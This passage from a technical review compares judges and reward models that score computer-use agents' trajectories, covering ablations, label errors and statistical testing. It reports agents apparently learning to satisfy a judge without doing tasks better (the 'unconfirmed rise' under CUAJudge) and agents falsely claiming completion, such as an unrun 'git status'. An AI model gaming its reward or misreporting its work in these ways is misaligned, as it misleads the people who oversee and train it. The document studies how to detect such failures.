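VeriCUA abstained on 18% of its AndroidWorld cases, 22% of its OSWorld cases and 30% of its ScienceBoard cases. Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failure in their overall accuracy. We can work out from their reported rates how many of the abstentions were really successes, assuming 74 AndroidWorld cases, which fits the percentages:

| Environment | Abstentions | Accuracy when it decided | Successes among the abstentions |
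|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 18% | 95.1% | 4 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 22% | 88.7% | About 42 of 79 |
| ScienceBoard | 30% | 91.6% | About 13 of 51 |

Treating an abstention as a failure is therefore acceptable for filtering training data but not for reinforcement learning, because about half of the OSWorld abstentions were successes. In reinforcement learning, it is better to leave abstentions out of the update.

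VeriCUA may also have made fewer mistakes on OSWorld than the official scripts indicate. It accepted 28 attempts that the scripts had marked as failures, but Sun and colleagues say the scripts were wrong about roughly 18 of them. Correcting those labels would raise its precision from 80% to about 93%.

### Queries that miss the mistake

A query finds only what it asks about. Dai and colleagues list examples of the probing tasks that ProRe generated, and some are narrower than the original task:

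| Original task | Generated probing task | A failure that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Take one photo | Find the most recent photo in the gallery | The agent took three photos |
| Delete the expense "Rental Income" | Find "Rental Income" in the app | The agent deleted other expenses too |
| Delete duplicate expenses but keep one of each | Verify that the list has no duplicates | The agent deleted every expense |

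The last column is hypothetical, and ProRe might still detect these mistakes in the original trajectory. Such mistakes do occur, though. In one of VeriCUA's test cases, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. An automatically written checking script and a judge that read the final screenshot both accepted the attempt. VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's record of stored media.

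VeriCUA saves the phone's app storage before each AndroidWorld task so that it can make such counts. Its instructions require exactly one new video when the task is to take one video, but they also prohibit adding requirements about anything the task doesn't mention. In the order example, VeriCUA would probably check the delivery address but not the customer's profile. A developer who already has the starting state could add one general check that nothing else important changed.

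A verifier agent that explores a live app can also damage the evidence, for example by accidentally saving a draft or deleting a file. ProRe tells its general model to ignore any change that the second agent caused, but that doesn't restore a deleted file. VAGEN relies on instructions and a second model's approval to block harmful actions when it repeats a check. VeriCUA is stricter, allowing only a fixed list of reading commands. It also compares the stored data it inspected before and after the check. On a phone, even reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does that last.

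### What the final state can't show

Some evidence disappears before the agent stops. An error message may stay on the screen for two seconds, and a fare may change an hour after the search. In a recorded phone task from *VeriCUA*, the agent had to find the nearest park. Its answer looked reasonable, but a map displayed 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. A check of only the phone's final state would probably have missed the error, because the map was no longer open and the phone's files probably didn't record which parks it had displayed.

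Other effects happen outside the environment that the scorer can inspect. VeriCUA can read any file on its Android test device because the researchers control it. But a developer whose agent books flights on a real airline's website has no access to the airline's database. They can check the confirmation on the booking page, but they can't see whether the agent held seats on three other flights. An email leaves the environment as soon as the agent sends it, and any copy in the sent folder proves only that the agent sent it.

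These systems also aren't designed to check the agent's path, such as whether it asked for consent before acting. Under VeriCUA's instructions for recorded tasks, the path doesn't matter if the final state is right. VAGEN can look at earlier screenshots, but it uses them to decide whether the agent completed the task, not whether it followed a policy.

If the score depends on the path, the developer has to save the relevant steps while the agent works. It is easy to forget to save the starting state. A developer can run new queries on a saved final state months later, but without a copy from before the first action, they may never find out which values the agent changed.

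## A compressed record with the raw evidence available on request

A developer can give the reward model a short note on every step and let it open the original screenshot or tool result when the notes leave something unclear. It doesn't have to read every raw step. Storing the originals preserves everything in the full transcript, but the score depends on which ones the reward model opens.

### How SeekJudge divides the work

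A judge that reads many screenshots at once has to find the one that decides the case and also read the deciding detail in it. Wan and colleagues separated these two jobs in SeekJudge, which uses four agents running on the same model:

- The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines on what changed.
- The Ground agent takes the raw action, such as a click at coordinates 128, 453, and names the element at that position.
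- The Seek agent reads the resulting timeline as text. It either gives a judgment or picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
- The Analyze agent answers the question from that one screenshot, without seeing the timeline.

The Seek agent adds each answer to its context and must give a judgment after at most eight rounds. It can ask several questions in one round, which is how it averaged more than eight questions on the longest fifth of trajectories.

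If Z_0 is the timeline and x_j is screenshot j, round r works as follows:

(j, q) = Seek(u, Z_(r−1))

Z_r = Z_(r−1) plus the question q and the answer Analyze(x_j, q)

Here, u is the task instruction. No agent reads more than two screenshots at a time, which avoids the competing images that lowered accuracy in the padding test. The two note-writing agents work from screenshots and raw actions, so a false claim in the acting agent's reasoning doesn't affect the notes.

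The judgment consists of seven scores from 0 to 100 for the trajectory and one of nine classes for each step. One score measures how reliable the evidence of success is, and another measures how reliable the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one number, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict. Three of the step classes count as errors: a wrong action, a pointless repetition, and a false claim that the task is complete.

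### The fare task with lookup

In the harder version of the fare task, the website clears the refundable box at step 11, and the extras page at step 25 has travel insurance already selected. With made-up notes and prices, SeekJudge's timeline could include these lines:

| Step | What the action hit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | "Refundable only" box | A tick appears and the list gets shorter |
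| 11 | Date field | The list reloads with flights for the new date |
| 12 | "Select" next to flight B | The flight's details open, with a fare of 170 dollars |
| 25 | "Continue" | A page of optional extras opens |
| 26 | "Continue" | The passenger form opens |
| 40 | "Go to payment" | The payment page opens, with a total of 194 dollars |

The total is 24 dollars higher than the fare, which gives the Seek agent a reason to look further:

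1. It asks which items make up the total in screenshot 40. The Analyze agent answers that the page shows only the total.
2. It asks which extras are selected in screenshot 25, and at what price. The answer is travel insurance for 24 dollars.
3. It concludes that the agent bought something the user didn't ask for.

This takes two of the eight rounds.

The notes contain no such clue about the refundable box, because they record the tick at step 8 but not its disappearance at step 11. The Seek agent would find this second mistake only if it happened to look at the box in a later screenshot.

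### What the notes and the lookups add

Wan and colleagues removed parts of SeekJudge and tested each version on CUAStepBench, their benchmark of 278 labelled trajectories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the Seek agent and Gemini 3.0 Flash the Analyze agent. Step F1 measures how well each version found the erroneous steps:

| Version | Trajectory F1 | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| No lookup | 72.6 | 38.7 |
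| No lookup, no element names | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| No lookup, no state-change notes | 67.1 | 34.3 |

Adding the state-change notes to the element names raised trajectory F1 by 5.5 points and step F1 by 4.4. Adding lookup raised them by another 2.3 and 7.0. A good digest therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in judging outcomes, while lookup matters more for finding the steps that went wrong. One likely reason is that a verdict on the whole task can be based on many notes, whereas a step label may depend on one detail that its note left out.

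Once the record included state-change notes, adding element names made almost no difference, and step F1 was slightly higher without the names. The names could still be useful with lookup, for example by helping the Seek agent choose a screenshot, but the experiment didn't test this.

It also didn't test lookup without the state-change notes, so we don't know how much lookup can make up for a poor digest. No version gave the same two models all the raw screenshots, so the table doesn't show whether a compressed record with lookup is better than a full transcript.

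The trajectory figures should be read with caution. About 145 of the 278 trajectories succeeded, judging by a human expert's results on the same cases. A judge that accepted every trajectory would have an F1 of 68.6, which is higher than the score of the version with only element names. The full system's precision of 64.0% and recall of 90.3% imply that it accepted more than half of the failures. About 11 extra false positives would be enough to explain the 2.3-point drop in F1 when lookup is removed.

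CUAStepBench is also unusually hard, because Wan and colleagues ran SeekJudge on a pool of candidates and kept only those it could not confidently classify as a success or a failure. Lookup might add less on ordinary trajectories, where the notes alone are enough to decide more cases, or it might add more, because the filter removed cases that SeekJudge had already decided with a lookup.

### A record made of the agent's own text

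Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, start from a record that needs no extra model calls to write, namely the acting agent's own reasoning and actions. Their system also has four agents:

1. The Selector reads this text and picks the steps that decide the outcome, which it calls milestones. For each one, it states what the screen should show.
2. The Verifier opens the screenshots before and after each chosen step and checks the statement.
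3. The Reviewer searches for gaps, such as a missing save or a repeated click that undoes the first one, and sends its doubts back for checking.
4. The Judge reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

The Selector gets at most six rounds and the Reviewer two. In a test on 1,409 trajectories averaging 19.8 steps, the Selector picked about seven steps per trajectory.

One of their cases shows how a question can repeat a mistake from the record. A phone agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. It typed "Hello, world!" with a lowercase w and didn't save the file. The Selector then asked the Verifier to confirm that the note began with "Hello, world!", copying the agent's version instead of the user's. The Verifier confirmed this and three earlier milestones, and a Judge working from these results alone accepted the run. When the Reviewer also took part, it questioned the capitalization,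 the unsaved file and the cursor position. After further checks, the Judge correctly rejected the run.

Li and colleagues measured what each part adds, using Qwen3-VL-235B for all four agents:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No Verifier | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| Verifier checks every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

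Without the Verifier, no agent checks the milestones against the screenshots, and precision falls by 15.6 points. Part of this drop may come from the test setup, in which the researchers marked every milestone as achieved instead of leaving it open.

Checking every step was also worse than checking a selection. Li and colleagues think the many small successes hid the few failures that decided the outcome. This fits the padding result, although here the distraction came from extra verdicts rather than extra images.

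The test set had 700 successes and 709 failures, so the Reviewer prevented about 59 false positives and caused about 43 extra false negatives. This tradeoff suits filtering better than reinforcement learning.

Starting from the agent's text has two drawbacks. The Selector rereads the full text history and every earlier check in each round, so its context grows much faster than SeekJudge's. The system also has less information to judge from when the agent writes little. On *AgentRewardBench*, OS-Themis found only 54.4% of the successes even with the 235-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the many successful Claude trajectories that contain actions without reasoning. They also blame the benchmark's small share of successes, but recall doesn't depend on that share.

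### Comparison on recorded trajectories

Wan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge-9B, on the recorded work of a SeekJudge that ran on larger models. They compared it with OS-Themis, with CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one input, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a judge. The last row and column of this table, for CUAStepBench, are calculated from the other figures:

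| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2 | 81% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9 | 79% |
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek and Gemini | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9 | 68% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2 | 71% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5 | 71% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 71.3 | 60% |
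| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.0% | 62.1% | 66.7 | 68% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 51.5% | 59.8 | 64% |
| Accept everything | – | 52% | 100% | 69 | 52% |

SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini are equally accurate, but SeekJudge-9B has a higher F1 because it is more lenient. When all three systems use the same untrained 8-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge has the highest F1 and the lowest accuracy. SeekJudge's design alone doesn't make a small model a better judge, at least with the threshold that Wan and colleagues used.

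Codex did clearly better, with much higher precision. It probably benefits from both a stronger model and the freedom to inspect the record in its own way, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The same Codex setup had also helped audit the benchmark's labels, which may have given it a small advantage. It flagged 51 labels, and human annotators then corrected 12 and discarded 7 disputed cases.

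SeekJudge's advantage is more convincing on *AgentRewardBench*:

| Judge | AgentRewardBench F1 | Precision | Recall | OmniGUIRewardBench F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 76.6 | 74.2% | 79.2% | 85.1 | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 62.6 | 75.2% | 53.6% | 83.8 | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.6 | 73.1% | 42.4% | 73.7 | 88.4% | 63.1% |

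On *AgentRewardBench*, SeekJudge-9B found many more successes than the other judges at nearly the same precision. On OmniGUIRewardBench, a set of 1,409 trajectories that Li and colleagues assembled, SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge had similar scores. OS-Themis reached an F1 of 87.2 on that set with Qwen3-VL-235B, so its low score in the table partly reflects the smaller model used there.

Wan and colleagues fitted the model that combines the seven scores, and its threshold, on all three benchmarks, which could have inflated SeekJudge's results. But the effect was small. When they scored each trajectory with a fit that excluded it, F1 was 75.9 on *AgentRewardBench*, 75.8 on CUAStepBench and 84.6 on OmniGUIRewardBench.

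Finding individual mistakes remained difficult for every system. SeekJudge with DeepSeek and Gemini had the best step F1, yet it found only 43.0% of the erroneous steps. SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini each found about 38%, and OS-Themis found 15.5%. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't score steps themselves, so Wan and colleagues added SeekJudge's step instructions to them.

### Fetching evidence for data analysis

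DataPRM, the process reward model in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, also fetches evidence before it scores a step. It can run code in the data-analysis agent's environment and use two tools to query other models about a document or an image. But it starts from the full history, its own earlier scores and comments, and the newest step, so the evidence it fetches supplements a full transcript instead of filling gaps in a compressed one.

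The paper gives an example of a mistake that only a lookup would reveal. An agent wrote code to draw a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran without an error and reported that it had saved the picture, but the zone wasn't on the map. A scorer that read only the code and its output accepted the step.

The researchers measured the benefit by having versions of the scorer choose the best of several attempts on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. With four attempts per task, a version that only reasoned in text reached 33.8%, and one that could repeatedly run code in the environment reached 36.7%. With 16 attempts, they reached 38.9% and 39.8%. If the benchmark has 450 tasks, which fits the percentages, the gain shrank from 13 tasks to 4. A version that repeatedly ran code without access to the environment reached 34.0% with four attempts and 38.9% with 16, so most of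 the benefit came from the evidence rather than the extra rounds.

DataPRM needed few lookups, averaging 0.87 tool calls per check. Each check took 24.7 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when many ran in parallel.

### Cost, delay and judging during the run

SeekJudge replaces one long input with many short ones. A 40-step run needs about 80 notes before the Seek agent makes its first query. Even so, SeekJudge was the cheapest judge at every trajectory length in a test on 43 cases, and Codex cost about a hundred times as much. These costs count text repeated between calls as free, because a server can reuse its earlier work on it. Wan and colleagues' server logs support this assumption, but a developer whose provider charges for repeated text would pay more.

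OS-Themis averaged 14.1 calls, 165,000 input tokens and 118 seconds per trajectory. Li and colleagues start judging each trajectory as soon as it ends, while other agents are still working. Collecting a batch took 3,420 seconds, so the judging added little delay.

SeekJudge can start even earlier. The notes on a step depend only on that step's action and screenshots, so the server can write them while the environment carries out the next actions. Suppose a run has T steps, the notes on one step take w seconds, and the final round of questions takes f seconds. The wait after the last action is then

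- judging after the run: T × w + f
- judging during the run: about w + f, if the notes keep pace with the agent

This assumes that the server writes the notes one step at a time. In Wan and colleagues' training runs, judging during the run cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction and shortened the full round by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

Writing each note without waiting for later steps is fast, but the writer can't know which details will matter. The writer of the note on step 25, for example, doesn't yet know that the final price will be too high. Lookup helps because the Seek agent can return to that step's screenshot after reading the whole timeline.

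### Mistakes that raise no doubt

The Seek agent uses the task, the notes and the answers so far to choose each screenshot. If two runs of the same task produce the same notes, the agent has no basis for asking a different first question about each run. It can therefore miss a mistake that leaves no trace in the notes, even though the evidence is in storage.

Suppose the notes mention a mistake with probability m. If they don't, the scorer asks the right question about the right screenshot with probability q, and the answer is correct with probability r. If the scorer always acts on a mistake it knows about, it catches this one with probability

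m + (1 − m) × q × r

With m = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the scorer catches the mistake 92% of the time if a clue elsewhere, such as an unexplained total, raises q to 0.8. Without a clue, q might be 0.1, and the scorer catches the mistake 73% of the time, barely more than the 70% it catches from the notes alone. In the fare task, insurance with a free trial that didn't charge the customer until the next month would have left the total unchanged, so the Seek agent would have had little reason to open screenshot 25.

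Using a better model to answer the questions raises r, which hardly matters when q is low. A developer has to make the scorer check things that look fine, for example by requiring at least one lookup for every requirement in the task, using the user's wording and the latest relevant screenshot. In the fare task, this would probably have revealed the empty refundable box. It would also have helped with the capital letter in the note, because the question would have contained "World" instead of "world".

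Requirements don't cover side effects, so the scorer also needs some questions that it asks every time. The Reviewer in OS-Themis works this way, with instructions to look for missing saves, extra clicks and actions that reverse earlier progress. But it looks for these risks in the agent's text, so it would miss insurance that the agent never noticed. For purchases, the developer could require the scorer to open every page where the agent submitted a form and check what was already selected.

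Random lookups are a weaker safeguard. If the evidence is visible in only one of 40 screenshots, opening four at random finds it 10% of the time. But across a few hundred runs, the developer could compare randomly chosen screenshots with their notes to see which kinds of detail the note-writer tends to leave out, and instruct it to include them.

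## Testing a representation before relying on its scores

In most comparisons so far, the judges differed in their models, instructions or training as well as in the representation, so the results may not hold for another developer's scorer. A developer with a few hundred labelled trajectories from their own agent can run a test that changes only the representation.

### The procedure

1. Decide what the score should mean and label the trajectories accordingly. The annotators should see the complete record, not one of the representations under test.
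2. Score every trajectory under each representation, using the same model, instructions, criteria and settings.
3. Repeat one run without changing anything, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
4. Add controls of equal length.
5. Compare the verdicts trajectory by trajectory, and report recall and specificity by length and type of failure.

The effect of a change in instructions can be mistaken for an effect of the representation. On the same *CUARewardBench* trajectories, a stricter prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's precision from 70.9% to 80.0% and lowered its NPV from 76.1% to 71.7%.

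The same benchmark also compares step scores in a way that mixes the two. One prompt included the trajectory only up to the current step, and the other included all of it. With the shorter record, GLM-4.5V, the strongest model in the test, approved 89.0% of the good steps and caught 44.5% of the bad ones. With the full record, it approved 66.1% of the good steps and caught 67.7% of the bad ones. The team attributes the stricter verdicts to the later steps. But the prompt for the full record also instructed the model to count any missing confirmation as an error, and it left out the code of the agent's actions. Any of these differences could have made the scorer stricter.

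If the scorer is trained, the developer has to train it separately on each representation, using the same trajectories and labels. Otherwise the test favours the format the scorer was trained on. If the scorer outputs a number, the developer also has to account for the decision threshold, for example by comparing recall at the same false-positive rate. Wan and colleagues found that, at CUAJudge's false-positive rate on *AgentRewardBench*, SeekJudge-9B identified 70% of the successful trajectories, while CUAJudge identified 54%.

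The length controls depend on the comparison. Suppose a 3,000-token summary beats a 60,000-token transcript. The summary may have better content, or the scorer may simply do better with less to read. Two extra versions help to separate these explanations:

- The summary plus 57,000 tokens of unrelated text. If it still beats the transcript, its advantage doesn't come only from being short. (The noise images in the earlier padding test had a similar purpose.)
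- Raw steps chosen at random, up to 3,000 tokens. If they do as well as the summary, summarizing added nothing beyond the shortening.

### Changing one input at a time

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, ran a test much like this on 1,019 trajectories of up to 100 steps, from websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. In the standard setup, the judge read all of the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the last five screenshots. The researchers then changed one part of the input at a time for twelve judges, and separately repeated the standard input with random sampling:

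| Change | Effect on average accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasoning and the actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Same input, random sampling | Little change | 6–9% |

A yes-or-no verdict can change only from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If f is the share of verdicts that changed and d the drop in accuracy, then

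- share that became wrong = (f + d) / 2
- share that became right = (f − d) / 2

Removing all the text changed about 15.0% of the verdicts from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning changed 6.7% from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right. So the reasoning misled these judges about three-quarters as often as it helped them.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the screenshot changes had no more effect than random noise. But the standard setup always chose the model's most likely next token, while the repeated runs sampled at random. Repeating the standard setup unchanged would probably have altered fewer verdicts, so the screenshot changes may have caused some of the 5–7% change in verdicts.

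Individual verdicts matter even when average accuracy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, each verdict is the reward for one attempt, so a wrong verdict on one attempt doesn't cancel out a wrong verdict on another.

### A paired comparison

Suppose a developer scores 300 trajectories under representations A and B:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 210 | 30 | 240 |
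| A wrong | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 228 | 72 | 300 |

A is right on 80% and B on 76%, a gap of 4 points. On 252 trajectories, both are right or both are wrong, so these don't show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If A and B were equally accurate, each of the 48 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The statistic is

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). The usual 5% standard requires a value of at least 3.84. An exact calculation for 48 coin flips gives 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so A could be much better than B or very slightly worse.

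If the true gap is 4 points and the two disagree equally often, the developer needs about 780 trajectories for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labelling their 1,019 trajectories, including several reviews, or 47 minutes for each one they kept. At that rate, labelling 780 trajectories would take about 610 hours.

An inconclusive overall result can also hide a clear difference. Suppose half of the 300 trajectories succeeded, and the 48 disagreements divide like this:

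| Trajectories | Only A right | Only B right | McNemar's statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 successes | 26 | 4 | 16.1 | Below 0.001 |
| 150 failures | 4 | 14 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| All 300 | 30 | 18 | 3.0 | 0.08 |

The scorer is more lenient with A than with B, accepting 22 more successful trajectories but also 10 more failed ones. A developer filtering training data might well choose B, despite its lower accuracy.

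The test assumes that the trajectories are independent. Attempts at the same task often share a scoring error, so 300 attempts at 60 tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 300 tasks. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole tasks at random, with all their attempts, and recalculating the gap each time. They should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because among 20 comparisons with no real difference, about one will pass the 5% standard by chance.

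### Cases that reveal what a representation loses

An ordinary sample may contain few trajectories on which the representations differ. The developer should add cases whose deciding fact appears early, late or only in a side effect, preferably in matched pairs. The fare task provides an example of each:

| Deciding fact | Successful run | Failed run | Representation at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The refundable filter stays on | The website clears it at step 11 | The last few steps |
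| Late | The payment page loads | The agent clicks "Go to payment", but an error appears | A list of actions |
| Side effect only | The agent removes the insurance | The agent leaves it selected | Steps chosen by relevance |

A scorer that rejects every run would get all the failed runs right, so each pair needs both runs and counts as a success only when both verdicts are right. With 30 pairs of one kind, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is precise enough to detect a representation that nearly always loses the fact.

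The overall results should also show accuracy on successful and failed runs separately. On the 284 hardest trajectories in *OSReward*, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was 69.7% accurate. Since about 70% of these runs had failed, rejecting all of them would have been about as accurate.

Grouping by length requires similar care. When Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on OSWorld trajectories, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% beyond 16 steps, and false positives rose from 20% to 37%. They say this is because the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task was completed. But the 37% seems to be a share of all trajectories, because it makes up most of the 43% that the judges got wrong. As with Operator's runs, the longer group may have contained more failures, which would raise that share even if the judges were no more likely to mark a failure as a success. Specificity in each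 length group would show whether the judges became worse at catching failures.

A representation's average score also depends on the mix of failures in the test runs. Annotators found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of the failed runs in *OSReward*. On the hard cases, judges caught these errors more often than misread screens or misplaced clicks, probably because bad plans are visible in the agent's text. A representation that keeps the text but few screenshots could therefore get a good average score and still do badly on an agent that mostly misreads the screen.

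### What existing test sets can't settle

Using a public benchmark saves labelling, but the rules for selecting its trajectories limit what it can test. *CUARewardBench* has 272 trajectories, 139 successful and 133 failed. It includes only trajectories with fewer than 25 steps, to limit the cost of annotation, so it is of little use for testing representations of long trajectories, where the choice of representation matters most. A representation that keeps only the last 25 steps would lose nothing on this benchmark, but would drop 96 steps from a run of 121, the median length in *AgentHorizon*.

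The benchmark also leaves out tasks that no agent completed and those that at least eight of the ten agent setups completed. Its 346 step labels cover only key steps, which are good actions that weren't obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable. A step scorer's accuracy on these key steps may be very different from its accuracy on routine ones.

Labels are uncertain even when experts write them. Wan and colleagues asked an independent expert to judge all 278 CUAStepBench trajectories from the same instructions, screenshots and actions that a judge receives. The expert disagreed with the final labels on about 53 trajectories, for an F1 of 82.2. Some of these disagreements probably come from the expert's mistakes and others from mistakes in the labels. A scorer that reached an F1 of 90 on this set might be better than the expert, or it might only reproduce the annotators' habits.

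Labels from hand-written rules also contain errors. Wan and colleagues ran Codex on about 1,000 trajectories with such labels, and its verdicts differed from the labels on 71. A human reviewer who didn't know which verdict came from which source agreed with Codex in 48 cases and with the rules in 23. This suggests that the rules were wrong on at least about 5% of the trajectories. Mistakes that Codex and the rules shared wouldn't show up in this review.

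Using more annotators reduces labelling errors but doesn't eliminate them. For *OSReward*, three people labelled each of 1,128 trajectories independently, and all three agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers then decided the rest or discarded them. When the team later re-examined 373 difficult candidates, it still found 18 wrong labels.

Random label errors make representations look more alike than they are. If a share e of the yes-or-no labels is wrong, regardless of which representation is right, then

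measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 4 points between two representations shrinks to 3.6. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because they can favour the wrong representation. For example, if the labels come from rules that read only the final database, a database snapshot will look better than a transcript that reveals a side effect. A human should therefore check the trajectories on which the representations disagree, without knowing which representation produced each verdict.

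### Offline accuracy and training results

All these tests are offline, meaning they use recorded trajectories from a fixed agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes in response to the scores, so it may start producing kinds of trajectories that the test set didn't include.

A scorer can also look more reliable offline by abstaining. *CUARewardBench* combined three judge setups and gave a verdict only when all three agreed. This reached a precision of 89.8% and a negative predictive value of 93.3%, but the reported rates imply that about 35% of the trajectories got no verdict. The paper didn't test the method in reinforcement learning, and warns that it could discard the most valuable training examples.

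Wan and colleagues did test their scorer in training, where it beat OSWorld's rules overall. The table shows each agent's success on held-out tasks according to those rules, averaged over Chrome, presentation and operating-system tasks:

| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
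| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

SeekJudge led the rules by 5.1 points for UI-TARS but only 1.5 for Qwen. The variation between repeated runs implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each agent, so the lead for Qwen could easily be chance. On the training tasks, however, Qwen succeeded more often when trained with the rules (56.2%) than with SeekJudge (48.9%). Success on the training tasks is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward.

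The researchers also checked whether Qwen was learning to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks better. They gave every training attempt two verdicts, one from the judge and one from the rules. If J is the judge's pass rate and G the rules' pass rate,

unconfirmed rise = (J_end − J_start) − (G_end − G_start)

Averaged over the three domains, the changes in percentage points were:

| Judge | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed rise | J − G at start | J − G at end |
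|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start of training and much more lenient by the end. An offline test on the untrained agent would have shown only the strictness. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise in score, but the agent also improved least with it. The unconfirmed part was 37% of the total rise for OS-Themis, 31% for SeekJudge and 83% for CUAJudge.

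Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real, because the rules sometimes reject valid solutions. An agent that learned more of these solutions would widen the gap by actually improving. That could explain much of a 4-point rise, but probably not a rise of 25 points.

### What else differed between the judges

These results don't show how much the representation contributed, because the judges differed in other ways:

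- SeekJudge gave a continuous score plus an average of its step scores, while CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave only a yes or no.
- Before training, the researchers fitted SeekJudge's scoring formula to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents, which OSWorld's rules had labelled. The other judges had no such calibration.
- SeekJudge ran on a model that the researchers had trained specifically for it.

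Further runs with UI-TARS on the presentation tasks suggest that the first two differences matter:

| Reward | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 30.4% |
| CUAJudge, yes or no | 33.5% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score only | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous and step scores | 38.8% |
| The same, without calibration on the agent's attempts | 36.5% |

When both judges gave only a yes or no, SeekJudge's lead over CUAJudge fell from 5.4 points to 2.5. A difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the smaller lead may be due to chance.

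Results from a single domain can also vary widely. Another version gave each step its own reward instead of averaging the step scores over the whole run. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered held-out success by 10.0 points for UI-TARS and raised it by 10.3 points for Qwen. With only 12 test tasks in that domain, neither result is strong evidence for or against the method.

To measure the effect of the representation alone, a developer would train the same agent with the same scorer, reward format and calibration procedure, changing only the scorer's input, and repeat each run several times. This takes many training runs, so it makes sense only for the two or three representations that did best offline. During training, the developer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the scorer. Where no rules exist for checking success, people can label a random sample of attempts from the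 start, middle and end of training, without seeing the scorer's verdicts.

### Warning signs

Some patterns of error point to a particular fault in the representation:

| Warning sign | Possible fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer accepts runs that end with a confident but false claim | It reads claims without enough evidence | Add tool results, or remove the reasoning and final answer |
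| It catches fewer failures on long runs | Truncation drops early evidence, or similar content distracts the scorer | Add the deciding step, then remove the rest |
| It rejects real successes because nothing confirms them | The evidence was never in the record | Query the environment or save its state |
| It misjudges what the agent clicked | It has to infer actions from screenshots | Add the action list and mark the click |
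| It misses errors that the agent made midway | The record covers mainly the end | Add a short note on every step |
| It finds wrong results but misses unwanted changes | Selection by relevance drops side effects | Compare the state before and after |
| Its reasons include facts that aren't in the raw log | The summarizer invented them | Require a step number for each fact |
| Its pass rate rises in training but an independent check's doesn't | The agent has found something that the record hides or the scorer misreads | Label recent accepted runs and look for a shared pattern |

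*OSReward* gives an example of the first sign. The task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account of its work suggested success, and several judges accepted the run.

Some of the judges' errors on *CUARewardBench* came from inferring actions from screenshots. In one case, an agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge concluded from the neighbouring screenshots that the agent hadn't confirmed the operation. *CUARewardBench* recommends marking the click on the screenshot. In *OSReward*, removing such marks didn't lower accuracy, probably because those judges could also read the list of actions.

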